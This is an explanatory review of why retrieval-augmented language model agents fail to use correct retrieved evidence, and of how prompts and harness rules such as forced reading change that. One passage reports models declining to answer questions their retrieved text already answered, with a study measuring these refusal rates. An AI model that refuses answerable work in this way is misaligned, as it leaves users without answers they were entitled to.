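# Why retrieval-augmented language model agents fail to use correct retrieved information, and what prompt design can change

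## How a retrieval-augmented agent produces an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for making a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answer from documents. Software searches a collection, such as a company's help pages, and copies the text it finds into the model's input next to the question. The model then writes an answer from both. In the newer form, the model works as an agent and runs the search itself. It chooses an action, such as searching or opening a document, gets the result, and repeats this until it answers.

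A retrieval-augmented agent can fail because its search misses the right document, but it can also find the right document and still answer wrongly. The second failure is easier to understand after seeing which text is in the model's context at each step and how it got there.

### Parametric memory and the first RAG system

A language model learns from a large body of text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The information it can then state without consulting any text is its parametric memory. For example, a model relies on parametric memory when it names the capital of France without looking it up.

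This memory stops growing when training ends. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, notes that it can be incomplete, wrong or out of date, and that it lacks whatever was missing from the training text, such as "a client's files, a product catalogue, yesterday's news". More training can add some of this, but it requires access to the parameters, which the makers of many commercial models do not release, and it can damage abilities the model already had.

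Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) proposed and named retrieval-augmented generation in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They gave a language model with 400 million parameters an external memory, an index of Wikipedia. They split the articles into 21 million passages of 100 words and used a neural network to turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects had similar vectors. A second network turned the question into a vector of the same length. The system picked the five or ten passages whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's vector (the sum of the products of their matching entries). It then joined each passage to the question and ran the model on each combined text.

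Write *x* for the question, *z* for a passage and *y* for an answer. The inner product fixes how much weight a passage gets, *p*(*z* | *x*), and in the simpler of the two versions the probability of an answer is

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), summed over the passages retrieved.

In words: the model rates the answer once beside each passage, and the system adds up the ratings, counting the better-matching passages for more.

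Most systems now use a cruder method. According to Tang and colleagues, the default is to leave the model unchanged and paste the question and all the retrieved passages into one prompt, which works with any model that accepts a long enough input. This removes the sum and its explicit weights, so how much each passage counts now depends on how the model processes the text.

In both versions, the model can still draw on its parametric memory, because retrieval adds text to the input without removing anything from the parameters. If the model learned one figure in training and a retrieved passage gives another, including the passage does not by itself determine which one the model outputs.

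### The headphones example (invented)

Take an invented case. A shop uses an agent to answer customers. One customer bought headphones on 20 March, opened them, and asks on 15 April whether they can be returned. The agent's search brings back two documents:

- the current returns policy, under which customers have 30 days to return goods, except that opened audio goods may be exchanged but not refunded;
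- an outdated policy with a limit of 14 days, which nobody removed from the collection.

There are 26 days between 20 March and 15 April, so the customer is within the current limit. Because the headphones are audio goods and the box is open, the correct answer is an exchange, not a refund.

### The agent loop

The 2020 system searched once, with the user's question as the query, and then answered. A designer can add more searches without turning such a pipeline into an agent. Tang and colleagues distinguish the two by who decides the next step. The model in an agent decides while it runs whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, whereas the designer of a pipeline sets the steps in advance.

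Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the loop the form that most later agents copy. The model writes a thought, which is a piece of reasoning in plain language, and then an action. The software carries out the action and returns an observation. Their agent had three actions for answering questions from Wikipedia: search for a page and get its first five sentences, look up a string and get the next sentence containing it, or finish with an answer. At step *t* the model has in front of it the whole record so far,

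*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. A thought counts as an action too. It changes nothing in the outside world and produces no observation, but it adds a line to the record, and later steps can build on that line.

The system prompt in *DeReAct* (2026) still requires exactly one thought and one action per response. Many current products replace the typed action with a structured request called a "tool call", but the cycle is the same. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. The model produces either a final response or a tool call. If it produces a tool call, the software runs the call, appends the output to the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer prompt.

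In a good run of the headphones case, the model notes that it needs the returns policy, searches for it, finds two policies among the results, opens the current one, counts the days, checks the exceptions and answers.

A multi-hop question, whose answer combines facts from two or more passages, needs a longer run. Suppose the customer had asked only, "Can I return what I bought last month?" The agent would have to find the order, learn from it that the item was a certain model of headphones, and only then look for the rule that covers such goods. A single search cannot do this because the later query depends on what the earlier one found (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, use a system prompt to instruct their agent not to search for the whole composed question. The agent is to search first for the linking item (the "bridge entity"),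 read the results, extract the item, and use it in the second search.

### Why search ranks by similarity

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages. The simplest method cuts the text after a fixed number of words, with some overlap between passages, and can split a thought across two of them. For example, the shop's 30-day rule could end up in one passage and the exception for audio goods in the next.

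Search then scores the passages against the query. Keyword search gives higher scores to passages that share more words with the query. Vector search, the method used in 2020, gives higher scores to passages closer in meaning, so "send back" can match "return". Hybrid search runs both and merges the two rankings. Roh and Han give a passage 1/(60 + *r*) points for rank *r* in each list, then add its points from the two lists.

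All these scores measure how closely a passage resembles a query, not whether it helps to answer the question. Information retrieval has long treated these as separate matters. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to William Cooper, who in 1971 separated topical relevance (whether a text is about the subject of the query) from utility (whether it is useful to the person asking). Search engines have mostly optimised for topical relevance because people can label it fairly easily, whereas usefulness depends on the user's task and situation and is hard to observe.

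The gap is widest where the answer depends on a rule. For such cases, Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, define the target as applicability, meaning that the rule's condition holds for the case. In their example, an editor working under Wikipedia's neutrality policy has to revise a sentence that describes Hamas as a "militant organization". Similarity search returns guidance on describing political movements. The rule that governs the sentence, on attributing disputed characterisations, ranks low because it shares little wording with the sentence.

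The shop example has the same problem. The two returns policies use nearly the same words, so they get nearly the same similarity score, which doesn't indicate which policy is still in force. The sentence that determines the answer refers to "audio goods" and may never contain the word "headphones", so a page on how to clean headphones could easily rank above it.

Conventional retrieval typically returns the most similar passages even when the collection contains nothing relevant (*GuidedRAG*, 2026). If the shop had never written a returns policy, the agent would still get its five results.

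As an alternative to similarity search, *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents ordinary command-line tools that find exact strings in the raw files and print the lines around them. An agent with these tools could find the exception by searching the policy for "audio". It would have to think of that word first, and the model would still have to judge what the matched line means for the customer.

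### Snippets and full documents

A search usually returns snippets, which are short extracts from documents, each with an identifier that the agent can use to open the full text. This keeps the prompt short. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tests agents on hard questions that they answer by searching a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents, which average 5,179 words. Five full documents would add about 26,000 words to the prompt with every search, so its standard search tool returns only the first 512 tokens of each result (a token is a word or part of one). For 86.5 percent of the questions, at least one document has the answer within those tokens, and for the rest the answer always comes later in the document.

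Designs differ in what they extract. Roh and Han's tool picks the five sentences most relevant to the query, wherever they are in the passage. This lets it find answers far down the page, but it also means text is selected by similarity a second time, so a sentence about audio goods can be left out because five sentences about returns rank higher.

Opening a document is a separate action from searching. In *HybridResearcher* (2026), the search tool lists five documents, each with an identifier, a web address, a similarity score and a snippet, and a second tool fetches the full text of exactly one of them. Fetched text can also be cut short. The document tool in *ACM* (2026) returns only the first 8,192 tokens.

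So the agent has to decide for each result whether the extract is enough, and prompts often try to steer that decision. The prompt in *TreeFlex* (2026) tells the agent to read promising results in full, on the ground that snippets alone are rarely enough. Roh and Han require the agent to open at least one passage before answering, unless a snippet contains the literal answer and matches the question's subject exactly. This exception is sensible for a date of birth, but it can mislead the agent in the headphones example, because "customers may return goods within 30 days" looks like a literal answer and the sentence that changes the outcome comes further down.

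### What the prompt contains when the model answers

By the time the model writes its answer, the software has assembled a long text from several sources. In the headphones example, it might contain the following:

| Part of the prompt | Who supplies it | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The shop's developers | Answer customers from the shop's documents; today is 15 April |
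| Tool descriptions | The developers | How to call "search" and "read" |
| Question | The customer | Bought on 20 March, opened, can they go back? |
| Earlier steps | The model itself | Its thoughts, its search query, its request to open the current policy |
| Retrieved text | The search software | Snippets of both policies, then the current one in full |

This, together with whatever the model has already written of its next output, is the context, meaning all the text available to the model at that moment. In the interface that Bolin describes, each item in the context has a role that determines how much weight the model should give its content. The roles, from highest to lowest, are system, developer, user and assistant. The model still receives everything as one sequence of tokens, and it produces each new token from that whole sequence and its parameters.

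Bolin notes that each new prompt adds to an exact copy of the previous one so that the server can reuse earlier computation. Mistakes and dead ends therefore stay in the context. After the agent opens the current policy, the outdated policy's 14-day rule is still there, a few hundred tokens from the correct rule and in much the same wording. On a long task, the text can approach the context window, the maximum a model can handle in one call. The software then replaces the text with a shorter version, which may omit details such as the audio exception.

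### Wrong answers with the right policy in hand

Suppose the search has worked and the current policy is among the results. The agent can still go wrong in at least five ways.

- It sees the 30-day rule in the snippet, never opens the document, and promises a refund.
- It takes the 14-day limit from the outdated policy and turns the customer away as too late.
- It follows its own idea of a usual returns policy, learned in training, and promises a refund although the text in front of it rules one out.
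- It reads the exception for opened audio goods, does not see that headphones are audio goods, and promises a refund.
- When the customer goes on to ask how long the battery lasts, it recites the returns policy, because that is the text it has.

When the model received the needed text but still answered wrongly, researchers call the error a utilization failure rather than a retrieval failure. The customer cannot tell what went wrong, because the agent promises the same refund whether it stopped at the snippet, fell back on a typical shop's policy or never connected headphones with audio goods. Preventing each of these errors requires a different change to the agent.

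## Telling a failure to use information from a failure to find it

If a shop's agent makes a customer a wrong promise, the shop needs to test more than the answer to tell whether to fix the agent's search or the way the model handles the text it gets.

Researchers can check whether the record of the run contains the documents that hold the answer. They can also skip the search, give the model those documents directly, and see whether it answers correctly. The two tests can give different results for the same error. Published rates of failing to use evidence range from about 4% to 73% of questions, and differences in how studies test for and count these failures explain a good part of that spread.

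### What counts as having the evidence

A wrong answer is a utilization failure if the needed evidence reached the model and a retrieval failure if it didn't, so telling them apart requires deciding what evidence was needed. Benchmarks usually use gold evidence, the documents that annotators marked as enough to derive the correct answer. A shop can rarely do the same, because nobody has worked out in advance the right answer to each customer's question and the documents that support it.

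*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question exactly when it makes some answer to that question plausible. The answer has to be of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a place. The context also has to support a definite answer, so incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is not sufficient.

A context can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is wrong. If the shop's collection held only the outdated policy, with its 14-day limit, the agent's context would still be sufficient, and the agent would wrongly turn the customer away despite using its evidence properly. If the context contains both policies, it is sufficient only if something in the text, such as a date, shows which one is in force.

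For multi-hop questions, the model is allowed to combine facts but not to invent a link between them. In an example from Joren and colleagues, the sentence "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not settle where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. The headphones are a borderline case under this rule, because the policy excludes refunds on opened audio goods but may not state that headphones are audio goods. Most people would call that common knowledge and the context sufficient, though a strict rater might not.

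The definition does not require a known answer, so software can apply it to live questions. Joren and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro written instructions and one worked example, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. A simpler check, whether the known answer appears in the text, matched them on 81%.

### Checking which documents the agent found

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) is the most detailed study of where search agents go wrong. It tested six agents on the 830 questions of *BrowseComp-Plus*, whose annotators had marked an average of 6.1 documents per question as evidence and 2.9 of those as gold. All six had the same search tool, which returned five extracts per query, and the same tool for opening a document. A run ended when the agent answered, reached 128 turns or 150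 minutes, or ran out of context window.

Liu and Zhu then sorted the wrong answers by a mechanical rule. They counted an error as a retrieval failure if no gold document had turned up at any point in the run, and as a utilization failure if at least one had. The rule uses only document identifiers and no model's judgment, although GPT-4o did judge whether the final answers were correct.

| Agent | Correct answers | Share of gold documents found | Runs without an answer |
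|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 12.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 16.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 9.8% |

Retrieval failures made up most of the errors in five of the six agents, between 51.6% and 64.1%. In the sixth, Kimi K2.6, 52.0% of errors were utilization failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost exactly the same accuracy as Kimi K2.6, but most of its errors were retrieval failures, so a developer could not tell from accuracy alone that the two agents need different fixes.

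On 366 questions, some agents found a gold document and others did not. The agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the agents that did not. Both groups answered the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain the gap, although agents that search well may also read well. The 2.2% accuracy shows that parametric memory was almost no help on these questions. About a quarter of the runs that found a gold document still ended in a wrong answer.

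A retrieval failure in an agent is often the model's failure too, because the model writes the search queries. All six agents used the same search engine, but the share of gold documents they found ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%, so the difference has to come from their queries.

### What the utilization count includes

A wrong answer counts as a utilization failure if the run found even one gold document, although the average question has almost three. Liu and Zhu therefore separate the runs that found all the gold documents from those that found only some. For Kimi K2.6, utilization failures made up 52.0% of errors, and 71.4% of those failures came from runs that found the full set, so the model had all the gold documents in about 37% of its errors. For gpt-oss-120b, 43.2% of the utilization failures came from runs with an incomplete set, and Liu and Zhu accept that counting these as utilization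 failures understates the model's retrieval problem.

A gold document also counts as found if only an extract of it appeared and the agent never opened the document. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) classifies this case separately, as a selection failure.

Under the rule, a run also counts as a utilization failure if the agent found a gold document and then filled its context window without answering, although there is no answer to examine. Leaving out unfinished runs cuts the share of errors classed as retrieval failures from 56.9% to 39.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch and from 48.0% to 24.4% for Kimi K2.6. So when Kimi K2.6 gave a wrong answer, it had already come across a gold document about three times in four. This figure is probably more useful for changing how the model reads, whereas the unfinished runs call for better stopping rules.

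Some answers marked wrong may be nearly correct. Liu and Zhu compared each wrong answer with the correct one by string similarity, which measures how many characters two texts share in the same order. They found that 19.9% of Kimi K2.6's wrong answers, 18.6% of GLM 5.1's and 17.7% of Qwen3.5's were close to the correct text and differed in things like capital letters, punctuation or added explanation. If the run had retrieved a gold document, such an answer adds to the count of utilization failures even though the model didn't misunderstand the text. Liu and Zhu say that cleaning up the answers would recover this loss with almost no effort. That seems too optimistic, since string similarity is a crude measure. "1978" and "1987" share three of their four characters in order and score 0.75, so Liu and Zhu would class this wrong year as a formatting error.

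### Handing the model the evidence

The other test is the oracle condition, which skips search and gives the model the gold evidence directly. If the annotators chose the right documents, any remaining error cannot be a retrieval failure.

Liu and Zhu ran this test with GPT-4o as the reader. It answered 87.4% of the questions correctly when it had only the gold documents and 87.5% when it had the wider set of evidence documents, so the extra text did not lower its accuracy. It failed on the remaining 12.5% despite having the evidence. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably fail on fewer. Some of these failures may come from mistakes in the benchmark's answers or in the judging.

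The oracle result is harder to compare with the agents' own scores. The six agents averaged 59.5%, 28.0 points below it, but the oracle result used GPT-4o as the reader, which is not one of the six. The gap therefore reflects both better evidence and a different reader, which is why Liu and Zhu describe it as a joint limit.

The same problem affects a claim in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions from 800 PDF documents. People who were given the right pages answered 99.4% of the questions correctly, against 82.2% for the best agent, and the paper attributes the gap to retrieval. But the comparison doesn't show how well the agent's model would have done with the same pages, because only people were tested that way.

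### The four-condition protocol

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, avoids this by keeping the model, the questions, the answer format and the scoring fixed and changing only the evidence. Each question goes to the model four times:

- with no evidence, to see what the model can answer from parametric memory or by guessing;
- with the full context, a long text that contains the evidence among other passages;
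- with retrieved evidence, meaning whatever a search over that long text returns;
- with oracle evidence, meaning only the passages that annotators marked.

Write *S* for the model's score. For the full-context or the retrieved condition, *c*, Xia computes

*R*(*c*) = (*S*(*c*) − *S*(none)) / (*S*(oracle) − *S*(none)).

The denominator is how much the evidence can help this model when nothing else interferes. The numerator is how much it helped under condition *c*. The ratio is the share of the possible gain that the model obtained.

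Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop tests its model on 100 customer questions. The model gets 20 right with no documents, 80 with exactly the right paragraphs, 65 with the complete set of policies in its prompt, and 50 with the results of a search. Then

*R*(full) = (65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.75 and *R*(retrieved) = (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.50.

On the 20 questions that the model misses even with the right paragraphs, it fails to read or reason correctly. It loses another 15 points when it has all the policies. This is also a failure to use information, because the needed paragraph is in the prompt but the surrounding text interferes. The drop to 50 with search is ambiguous, because the search may have missed the paragraph or the model may have overlooked it in the results. Only checking what the search returned can show which happened.

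*R*(retrieved) depends heavily on the no-evidence score. If the shop's model could already answer 45 questions from general knowledge of returns policies, the same 50 correct answers with search would give *R*(retrieved) = (50 − 45) / (80 − 45), or about 0.14, because search would have added only five.

The ratio is not meaningful when the oracle score is no higher than the no-evidence score, because there is then no gain to measure against. Xia computes it over groups of similar questions and discards any group where this happens. In a set of 200 multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles, this removed 9 or 10 of the 38 groups, depending on the model. All of them were comparison questions, on which the models scored between 0.70 and 0.78 out of 1 without evidence. The ratio can also exceed 1 if the annotators' passages leave out a helpful neighbouring sentence that search includes, and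 it can fall below 0 if the retrieved text makes the answers worse.

Xia's main comparison covered three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. On synthetic questions, the models scored 0.51 to 0.54 with the full context and 0.85 to 0.99 with retrieved passages. On the Wikipedia questions, they did better with the full context, scoring 0.67 to 0.73 against 0.56 to 0.59 with retrieved passages, because a search limited to three chunks of text often missed one of the facts the model had to combine. Stronger search narrowed this gap but did not reverse it. So the low full-context score on the synthetic questions reflects a failure to use evidence, while the low retrieved-passage score on the Wikipedia questions largely reflects a failure to find it. The models are small by current standards, so the scores themselves may not carry over to larger ones.

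### Text on the right topic that lacks the decisive condition

Both tests are weakest when the agent has retrieved useful information but not quite enough of it. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) collects such cases from memory systems, which store notes from earlier conversations so that an agent can retrieve them later.

In one case, the agent read that a character called Thorne starts building miniature clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The system stored notes and later retrieved two of them. One described Thorne building the automatons, and the other recorded that he keeps a motivation chart with stickers for weeks when his focus spikes. The question was whether he would start one today, with his motivation at about 5 out of 10. The model replied that he probably would not begin a full new build but might tinker. The correct answer was no.

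This is a utilization failure if the test is whether the system retrieved at least one relevant memory, since both notes are about Thorne's automatons or his motivation and the answer is wrong. It is not one under the definition of sufficient context, because the notes omit the threshold of 8, which is needed to decide the case of 5. Garg and colleagues take the second view and attribute the error to the note-writing step, which dropped the number.

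The labels differ because relevance is a property of each passage, while sufficiency depends on the whole context and the question. A context that answers the question will normally contain at least one relevant passage, but a context with relevant passages often doesn't answer the question. The "one relevant passage" rule therefore counts at least as many utilization failures as the sufficiency test. In the Thorne case, sufficiency is the better guide to a repair, because the number was no longer in the context and no instruction to read carefully would have recovered it. The model's hedged reply was a fair summary of the context it had.

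The headphones agent faces the same problem if it sees only the extract with the 30-day rule. The extract is relevant and comes from the gold document, so a check of document identifiers would record a utilization failure. But the agent failed to open the document, so the exception for opened audio goods is not in its context.

Garg and colleagues contrast such cases with what they call reasoning failures, where the system retrieved the decisive condition but the model did not apply it. In their first example, a man named Marek gives a carved coin only to friends of at least seven years. According to the retrieved note, he is "usually ready to offer" it after seven years. Asked about a friend of eight years, the model answered "Probably — but not guaranteed", which the benchmark marked wrong because the expected answer was yes. That verdict is debatable, because the note included the word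 "usually" and a rule about who may receive the coin does not promise it to everyone who qualifies. Graders can therefore disagree about whether a model failed to use information, even when they can read the retrieved text.

### Wrong answers with sufficient context

Joren and colleagues used their definition to sort the answers that four models, all current in late 2024, gave to questions from three existing datasets. The models were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 27B. They did better when the context was sufficient, but when they failed they usually gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining (declining to answer). Some of these errors were not the models' fault, because the dataset's official answer contradicted the source text. In others, the text contained all the facts but the model combined them wrongly.

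Adding retrieved text also made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions with no documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this drop is desirable, since retrieval is meant to make questions answerable. But the models also answered many questions wrongly when the text was insufficient and they should have declined. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text may raise a model's confidence, even if the text is not enough to answer the question, but they did not test this explanation.

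A correct answer does not prove that the context was sufficient either. The models answered 35 to 62% of the questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the text contained one piece of information the model lacked, and the rest came from its parametric memory.

A model can also fail to use information by declining to answer when the text it has is enough. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 did this on 25.9% of the questions, GPT-5 on 6.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.6%. Counting only confident wrong answers would overstate how well Claude Sonnet 4 uses evidence. A prompt that encourages caution could make these refusals more common.

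### Why published rates differ

The lowest rates come from *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026), which tested 1,540 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark that asks what speakers said in ten long conversations. The study combined three ways of storing the conversations with three ways of searching them, and in each of the nine resulting systems GPT-5-mini answered from five retrieved memories. Utilization failures stayed between about 4 and 8% of all questions, while retrieval failures ranged from 11 to 46%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the model reliably uses relevant text when retrieval supplies it.

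Those percentages are shares of all questions, including the ones the system answered correctly. Dividing by the wrong answers gives a different impression. For the systems that stored the raw conversation in chunks, the figures work out as follows:

| Search method | Retrieval failures, of all questions | Utilization failures, of all questions | Utilization failures, of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
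| Keyword | 35.3% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| Vector | 15.8% | 5.4% | 24.3% |
| Hybrid, with a model choosing the best five | 11.4% | 6.2% | 33.0% |

The rate of utilization failures per question barely changes from one row to the next, but their share of errors almost triples because better search removed the other errors. A developer deciding whether to replace keyword search should look at the first column. For one who already has the hybrid system, about a third of the remaining errors are utilization failures, which a different search method will not fix. Yuan and colleagues separately counted answers that contradicted the retrieved memories, which occurred on 1.2% of questions in the hybrid system. Others would call these utilization failures too, which would bring the share to about 39%.

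Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, reached the opposite conclusion on a similar problem. They asked 13 memory systems about facts that a user had mentioned in earlier sessions, including how those facts had changed over time. To trace the errors, they checked whether a simple search tool could find the session containing the evidence for each of 300 questions. The tool failed to find it for 7.0% of the questions. For another 73.3%, the tool found the session but the system's original answer was still wrong, so failures to use information made up about 91% of the errors.

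But a session is a long stretch of conversation, and a system can reach it without showing the model the decisive sentence. When Long and colleagues gave the answering model, GPT-4o mini, the exact memory it needed, it correctly answered 80 to 84% of the previously failed questions for all 13 systems. The model could usually use the evidence once it was picked out, so many of these errors would probably count as retrieval failures under the sufficient-context definition. Long and colleagues treat only the direction of the imbalance as a finding, because its size depends on the search tool they chose.

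The share of errors that count as failures to use information depends on whether finding it means reaching the right document or the right page. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, 35.7% of 3,273 agent errors came from the wrong document, 23.0% from the right document but the wrong page, and 28.8% from the right page with a wrong answer, while 12.6% were refusals. Failures to use information make up 51.8% of the errors if reaching the right document is enough, and 28.8% if the agent must reach the right page.

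| Study | The evidence counts as found when | Utilization failures, of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Zhu | At least one gold document turned up during the run | 36–48% in five agents, 52% in Kimi K2.6 |
| Yuan and colleagues | A judge model rates at least one of five memories relevant | 33% with raw chunks and hybrid search |
| Long and colleagues | A simple search tool can reach the right session | 91% |
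| *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* | The agent reached the right page | 29% |

These studies also differ in their questions and models, so the definitions do not account for the whole spread. In their second experiment, Liu and Zhu ran four of their agents on 200 questions over the open web. No annotator had marked any documents there, so a judge model decided whether the facts an agent had gathered were together enough to answer the question. Retrieval failures rose to between 68 and 88% of the errors. The open web is harder to search than a fixed collection, which would produce more retrieval failures under any definition, and requiring sufficient facts instead of a single gold document also pushes the count up.

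Stronger models tend to have fewer retrieval failures, so utilization failures make up a larger share of their errors. Among the agents that searched the PDF collection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went to the wrong document on 4.0% of all questions and misread the right page on 8.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro went to the wrong document on 21.4%.

### Measurements on newer models

The most recent comparison is *VELD-QA* (2026), a dataset of questions about long documents whose pages the models receive as images. The models tested include GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI's 2026 generation. Each model answered once with the gold pages and once with pages chosen by search, with the same prompt and image resolution. GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models scored 35 to 39 points lower with search when the top three pages lacked a gold page, but only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower when the top three included every gold page. GPT-5.4's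 loss was more mixed, with missing pages accounting for 5.1 of the 8.0 points it lost overall.

Two older Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost 25.9 and 19.9 points respectively even when search had returned every gold page. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. Checking which pages the search returned, or even which pages the model cited, would not have caught these mistakes.

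The small losses for GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models measure how much worse a model does when search supplies the pages than when it has the gold pages alone. If a model misreads a chart in both conditions, the error doesn't add to the loss, so these losses are not full utilization rates. They do show that, on this task, a few irrelevant pages next to the right ones did these newer models little harm.

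## Agents that answer without reading what they found

An agent can find the right document in a search and still answer without opening it. In the headphones example, an agent that fails this way promises a refund after seeing only the snippet with the 30-day rule.

This failure occurs only when a model controls what it reads. An agent has to request a document's full text, and nothing in the basic loop stops it from answering instead. When a pipeline pastes search results into the prompt, the model can misread a passage but always receives it.

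A model that answers from a snippet alone may still reason well. Given only the 30-day rule and a purchase made 26 days ago, it can soundly conclude that the customer can return the headphones. More careful reasoning would not reveal a sentence the snippet leaves out, so the agent has to open the document.

### How often agents skip the reading

Roh and Han measured this failure in 12,000 runs. They took 1,000 questions from each of three sets of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue) and ran each question under four set-ups: GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini at minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini at medium effort, and GPT-5 mini at minimal effort with an added rule about reading. Reasoning effort controls how much a model deliberates before it acts or answers. Every agent had at most ten steps and two tools, one that searched and returned snippets of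 five passages and one that read a single passage in full.

From the logs, they picked out wrong answers that followed too little reading, in any of these senses:

- the agent read nothing before it answered;
- the name it gave as its answer appeared only in snippets, never in a passage it had read;
- the passages it had read mentioned fewer than 80% of the people, places and other named things in the question.

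In the runs without the added rule, 1,725 wrong answers met one of these conditions. The agent had read nothing in 56.8% of them, 9.3% relied on a snippet, and 33.9% fell under the 80% threshold. Only the first category can be read directly from the log. The other two depend on name-matching software, which can miss a name that the passage words differently.

GPT-4o mini nearly always read something before answering, but GPT-5 mini at minimal effort answered without reading on 21.8% of HotpotQA questions, 26.4% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 65.5% of MuSiQue questions.

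Many of the answers agents gave without reading were correct, including 58.1% of those on HotpotQA. A snippet can contain the answer, and the model has sometimes learned it in training. For the 980 wrong answers, Roh and Han checked whether the name the agent gave appeared in the first 300 characters of any retrieved passage. It appeared in 23.7% of cases and was absent in 58.5%, which they interpreted as unsupported guessing. However, the agent had seen the five sentences most relevant to its query, which may come later in a passage. When Roh and Han searched the whole passages, they found the name in 60.3% of cases, so the share of pure guesses is uncertain.

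Roh and Han also counted the wrong answers that came after the agent had read at least one gold passage. Of all 3,807 wrong answers, 46.5% involved only too little reading, 21.4% involved only errors after reading gold evidence, and 11.2% involved both. They conclude that these are largely separate problems. But their copy of MuSiQue had no gold labels, so none of its 2,085 wrong answers could count as an error after reading gold evidence. In the other two datasets, about 25% of wrong answers involved both problems. The problems still look mostly separate, but the figures can't show which is more common.

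### A rule that rejects unread answers

The added rule, which Roh and Han call READ-GATE, works in the software around the model. If the agent tries to answer before reading anything, the software rejects the answer and returns a message that begins "You attempted to answer before reading any evidence" and instructs the agent to read a promising passage first. The loop then continues. The model, the search engine and the reasoning effort stay the same.

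GPT-5 mini was rerun on the questions where it had skipped reading, this time with reading enforced. Its accuracy rose from 58.1% to 73.0% on 215 HotpotQA questions, from 42.1% to 62.1% on 261 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, and from 22.5% to 37.4% on 617 MuSiQue questions.

Over all 1,000 questions in each set, the rule added 3.2, 5.3 and 9.4 points. These gains nearly equal the share of skipped questions multiplied by the gain on those questions, which on MuSiQue is 0.617 × 14.9, or 9.2 points. The rule helped most on MuSiQue because the agent skipped reading there so often, not because each reading helped more. The rule also raised the average number of steps on MuSiQue from 2.90 to 4.97 and the retrieved text from 9,711 to 14,192 tokens per question.

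The rule checks only that the agent has opened something, so the shop's agent could satisfy it by opening the outdated policy. This hardly mattered in the experiment, because 94% of the enforced readings on the two sets with gold labels landed on a gold passage, but it would matter more in a collection full of near-duplicates. The rule also did not improve how the agent used a passage after reading it. In runs where the agent read something both with and without the rule, the odds of a wrong answer after reading gold evidence were the same.

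Agents may also open a document and not act on it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) reports that in over 90% of attempts, agents saw documentation saying that a command "returns the complete solution to this task", but they used the command in fewer than 7%. A prompt rule telling agents to read what they find would not help here, because these agents had already seen the documentation.

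### The same demand as an instruction

The original system prompt already told the agent to read what it found before answering, except when a snippet contained the literal answer. Roh and Han wrote a stricter version that removed the exception and told the agent not to answer until a reading action had succeeded.

| Questions | Condition | Answered without reading | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Original prompt | 21.8% | 79.6% |
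| | Stricter prompt | 12.4% | 79.6% |
| | Rule | 0.3% | 82.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Original prompt | 26.4% | 64.4% |
| | Stricter prompt | 20.7% | 61.6% |
| | Rule | 0.3% | 69.7% |
| MuSiQue | Original prompt | 65.5% | 34.2% |
| | Stricter prompt | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| | Rule | 3.8% | 43.6% |

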